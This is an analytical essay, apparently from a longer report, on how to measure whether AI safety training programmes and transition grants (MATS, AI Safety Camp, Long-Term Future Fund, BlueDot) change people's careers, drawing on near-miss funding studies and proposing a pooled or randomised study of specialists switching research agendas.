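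When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they might have done that winter instead, 24 percent mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13 percent mentioned it with one. Scholars could choose several answers, so between 24 and 37 percent thought they might have done alignment research anyway. Twenty-one percent mentioned working at a technology company outside alignment. These were guesses about a single winter, and a scholar who spent it at a technology company could have entered the field in the spring.

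Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that the programme mainly aims to speed talented people into AI safety careers, and that getting people jobs they would never otherwise have had is a secondary aim. MATS picks the strongest applicants, and Kidd argued that they would presumably take a better offer if they had one. He added that Marius Hobbhahn had told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without the programme. Kidd also cited Jesse Hoogland, who thought that something like his organisation's research agenda would have appeared anyway, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year.

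The auditor pointed out that a programme that aims to get people into the field faster can be judged on how fast they get there. Time to a first job in the field is easy to observe, and MATS could compare it between fellows and applicants it narrowly rejected. Hobbhahn's and Hoogland's answers are informative because both had thought about what they would have done without the programme and reached different conclusions, but founders of successful organisations are not typical alumni.

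Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's effects internally and in detail several times, but had not published the results. He suspected that such work could be better than an outsider's, because few evaluators have the technical knowledge to judge alignment research. He may be right, and the funder may well know much more than the public does. But nobody outside can check the method, and other participants in the discussion noted that deciding whether to renew a grant differs from measuring what would have happened without it.

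Some funders seem to want better evidence. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes $13 million in grants to 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers, most of them outside AI. Applicants monitored their results in very different ways, and Coefficient Giving is considering a project to set clearer standards. ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses and was not among the 17, published its own impact assessment after reading the audit and plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

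There is even less evidence about whom employers would have hired instead of the recipients. The auditor found only one organisation that had come close to addressing this, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which had counted 15 cases in which an employer hired a candidate it was not otherwise considering. To learn more, an evaluator would have to ask employers who else was on the shortlist and how much worse the next-best candidate was.

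### Arb Research's study of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp took a more direct approach and commissioned an outside assessment from Arb Research, a consultancy. Arb looked up what 101 participants in three online camps had published before and after attending, excluding their camp projects and any work that followed from them. Twenty-one had published work related to AI safety for the first time after the camp.

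Some of the 21 already had research experience in AI or a nearby field and might have been moving into safety research anyway. Arb excluded them, which left eight people, or 7.9 percent, who had plausibly changed course. The drop from 21 to eight shows how much the estimate depends on judgement, since Arb had no comparison group of similar people who did not attend the camp. A student who attended and then published a first AI safety paper in 2022 might have done so without the camp.

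In a survey Arb also ran, four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If none of the 225 people who didn't reply would have called it pivotal, the share is 1.6 percent. Arb settled on a range of 5 to 10 percent.

The camp cost somewhere between $60,000 and $300,000 for about 100 participants. Arb's central estimates of the cost per new researcher were $12,000 and $30,000. At the lowest survey figure of 1.6 percent, that cost would be between $37,500 and $187,500. Even the top of that range is below the $210,000 per additional mover that BlueDot would pay at an assumed share of 30 percent. However, the camp's researchers may have needed much more training afterwards, so the two costs aren't directly comparable.

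Arb disclosed that its directors had attended the camp and had friends in its community. Sam Holton, who led the study, had expected to find that the camp had changed almost no one's career, and was surprised by the result.

Arb's study was designed to measure entry into the field. It counted only people with no earlier publications in the field, so an interpretability researcher who joined a camp project on agent foundations and stayed with it could not have been among the eight. MATS's survey has a similar gap, because alumni would have ticked the box for working on alignment whether or not they had changed agenda.

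### Following up individual grants

Fewer people have followed up on personal grants. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched online for the outcomes of 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them. Eleven had gone as well as expected or better, three had fallen short of hopes and three had failed. Sempere found too little information to judge the other six, which accounted for 36 percent of the money, and left out five other grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

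These ratings measure how successful a grant was, not how much of that success depended on the grant. The fund gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment, and the average audience per video then rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected. But Miles was already making the videos and earned around $12,000 a year from Patreon, so some of that audience would probably have come without the grant. Sempere adjusted the cost per view to account for this.

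Recipients who had already done the kind of work they proposed did significantly better, according to Sempere. People seemed to start the work unpaid, show that they could do it, and receive money for it later. A fund that uses this pattern to choose recipients will prefer specialists who stay with their current agenda over those who switch, because someone entering a new agenda has no record in it. It will also tend to fund people who have already found a way to do the work without pay.

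The fund later said it was evaluating some of its training grants, with outside help if possible, and expected to publish the results eventually. Based on quick internal checks, it thought these grants often helped people start useful work sooner. No such evaluation seems to have appeared before the fund closed.

The closest thing to a recent follow-up covers 36 people who continued their research for four months in 2024 after finishing the main MATS programme. Most had to raise their own funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund or Coefficient Giving. Of the 18 who responded to MATS about five months after the extension ended, eleven were working full-time on AI safety and three had no job or other position. A third of the 18 were doing independent research, so some of those counted as working in the field may have had another grant.

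This follow-up had no comparison group, although one was available. Fifty people had applied for the extension, and MATS had turned down 14, who had completed the same programme under similar mentors. Fourteen is too few for a firm conclusion, but if ten of them had also been working full-time on AI safety by December 2024, readers would have viewed the eleven differently.

### How a near-miss comparison works

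Near-miss applicants are those who scored just below the line for acceptance. Comparing them with applicants just above it works like Ganguli's comparison around the Soros threshold, but uses reviewers' scores instead of a count of papers. If a funder can afford 50 grants, the applicants ranked 50th and 51st may differ by half a point that one reviewer happened to give.

The best-known example comes from the Netherlands, where a national funder gives recent doctoral graduates up to €250,000 each. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) uses the review scores of winners and losers to compare the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

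Twenty-six percent of the narrow winners later won a larger mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of the near misses. After eight years, the winners had also received about €180,000 more in funding, not counting the first grant. They were more likely to become full professors (28 percent compared with 19 percent). But the first grant produced no visible rise in publications or citations.

Bol and his co-authors checked whether the funding line itself caused the difference in later funding. Applicants ranked two places apart had similar chances of later funding unless the line fell between them. Publications and citations from before the competition did not jump at the line, which suggests that applicants just above and just below it had started out alike.

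Part of the gap arose because only 40 percent of near misses applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59 percent of winners. This was not because they had left academia or the country. If near misses had applied as often as winners, and one in four applicants had still succeeded, about 15 percent of all near misses would have won. Discouragement therefore seems to explain roughly a third of the gap. For transition grants, this means that a rejection can push someone out of the field, so a comparison with near misses measures the benefit of the money plus any harm from the rejection.

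Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis for 14 programmes at six funders in Europe and North America. Among all applicants, 26 percent of those who had won early funding later won more, compared with 15 percent of those who had not. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. So most of the 11-point gap came from existing differences between the winners and the other applicants. A transition funder that compared its recipients with everyone it had rejected could easily overstate the effect of its grants several times over.

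Results can also change over time. *Early-career setback and future career impact* found that applicants who narrowly missed a grant from the National Institutes of Health received on average $290,000 less from the agency than narrow winners over the first five years, but that the difference vanished over the next five. Data from only the early years would have made a delay look like a lasting loss. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, which covers applicants in the United Kingdom, again found that winners later attracted more research income but otherwise did no better overall. Women who won, however, increased their citations and influence more than women who lost, so an average can hide an effect on one group.

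None of these studies measured whether winners changed topic. Mancuso and Broström did so for Swedish applicants and found that winners moved towards the subject of the call no faster than losers. But they compared winners with losers in general, not only those near the funding cutoff.

### A study of specialists

The same method could show whether transition grants redirect alignment specialists. A usable study must define "specialist" before anyone looks at the results. A reasonable rule would require at least two years of work in one alignment agenda, three public papers or substantial posts in it, and an application that proposes to work on or explore a different one. Two people who don't know who received money could apply the rule separately, then discuss any disagreements.

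The comparison group would be specialists who met the same rule and whom the funder narrowly turned down. It should exclude strong applicants whom Coefficient Giving rejected under its rule about equivalent support. They will often change research agendas using their other funding, so including them would make the grants look useless. The study should also record any funding that the remaining applicants in the group find later.

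The estimate must account for near misses who found a similar grant elsewhere. Suppose 50 percent of recipients change agenda and 38 percent of near misses do, but 40 percent of the near misses found a similar grant. Being above the funding line then raised the chance of having a grant by only 60 percentage points, so the effect of a grant is about 20 points (the 12-point difference divided by 0.6). Ganguli made the same adjustment for the Soros grants.

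Researchers would then look at each person 18 months after the decision. The auditor of the 17 programmes proposed that interval for newcomers, and it suits specialists too. A one-year grant would have ended six months earlier, long enough for many of those who had moved to the new agenda only temporarily to have gone back.

A study would have to measure two outcomes. The first is pivot size, which is how far a person's new work departs from their old work, measured here from texts instead of journals. The second is the agenda on which the person now spends most of their time, as judged by raters who don't know who received a grant. Pivot size alone would be high for someone who had left alignment for biology, and couldn't be calculated for someone who had spent the year reading and published nothing. The raters' judgement covers both cases, but it depends on where they draw the boundaries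 between agendas. They would have to decide in advance, for example, whether a move from interpretability to AI control counts. Repeating the measurements after three years would help to distinguish specialists who would never have moved without a grant from those who would have moved later.

Numbers are the main difficulty. Suppose that 30 percent of near misses change agenda anyway and that the grant raises this to 50 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each group needs about

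7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 90

people. If the grant raised the share only to 40 percent, each group would need about 350. If it raised it to 70 percent, 21 would be enough.

No alignment funder has close to 90 such recipients. In the sample of 29 Long-Term Future Fund grants, at most two paid for redirection. At that rate, a funder would have to make about 1,300 similar grants to reach 90, and the Long-Term Future Fund made just over 820 grants of every kind in its lifetime. BlueDot's 84 transition grants would be too few even if they had all gone to specialists changing agenda.

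Funders would therefore have to pool their records. Coefficient Giving, BlueDot, the Transformative AI Fund, Lightcone Commons and MATS could each supply scores and decisions, and a researcher could measure how far each applicant's score was from the funding cut-off in their own round. Traag and colleagues did something similar for programmes with different scales, several of which had no exact cut-off. However, pooling would count a $63,000 stipend and a two-year salaried post as the same treatment, so a null result might conceal that one scheme works and another doesn't.

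Selection in this field is noisy, which helps when comparing grant recipients with applicants who narrowly missed out. An unsigned analysis of MATS applications, dated May 2026, found that application contents explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings. It also mentions about 120 offers and a waiting list of 63 people for the summer 2026 programme, which provides a ready-made comparison group. The analysis is of unclear origin, so its figures need confirming. Noise helps less when a funder accepts everyone above a fixed standard, as ML4Good sometimes does, because applicants just below the standard may differ from those accepted in a way that matters.

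Comparing applicants near the cutoff also gives little information about the best ones. One organiser replied to the audit that a course may exist mainly for its top three participants, none of whom is near the cutoff. The auditor answered that the strongest people are also the most likely to succeed without help. That answer is less convincing for specialists, because a very strong interpretability researcher has the best-paid job to give up and may be the least likely to move without a grant.

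Pooled old records may still include only a dozen or two specialists who asked to change agenda. A funder could advertise grants for that purpose and choose randomly among the applicants it considered good enough. If it received 60 credible applications in each of three rounds and funded 30 each time, it would have 90 people with grants and 90 without. At $100,000 each, the grants would cost $9 million, well above what BlueDot has committed to transition grants so far, though the money would pay for research as well as the experiment.

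Kidd objected to drawing lots at MATS because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they teach. This objection is weaker for a cash grant, where the funder alone decides. Privacy is a greater obstacle. Applicants gave their details only to get a grant, and a specialist may not want an employer to learn that they tried to leave. Funders would need new consent from past applicants and could ask future applicants for it on the application form. They would also have to publish results only for whole groups, because the field is so small that a line about a theorist who applied in 2025 to work on interpretability could identify the person.
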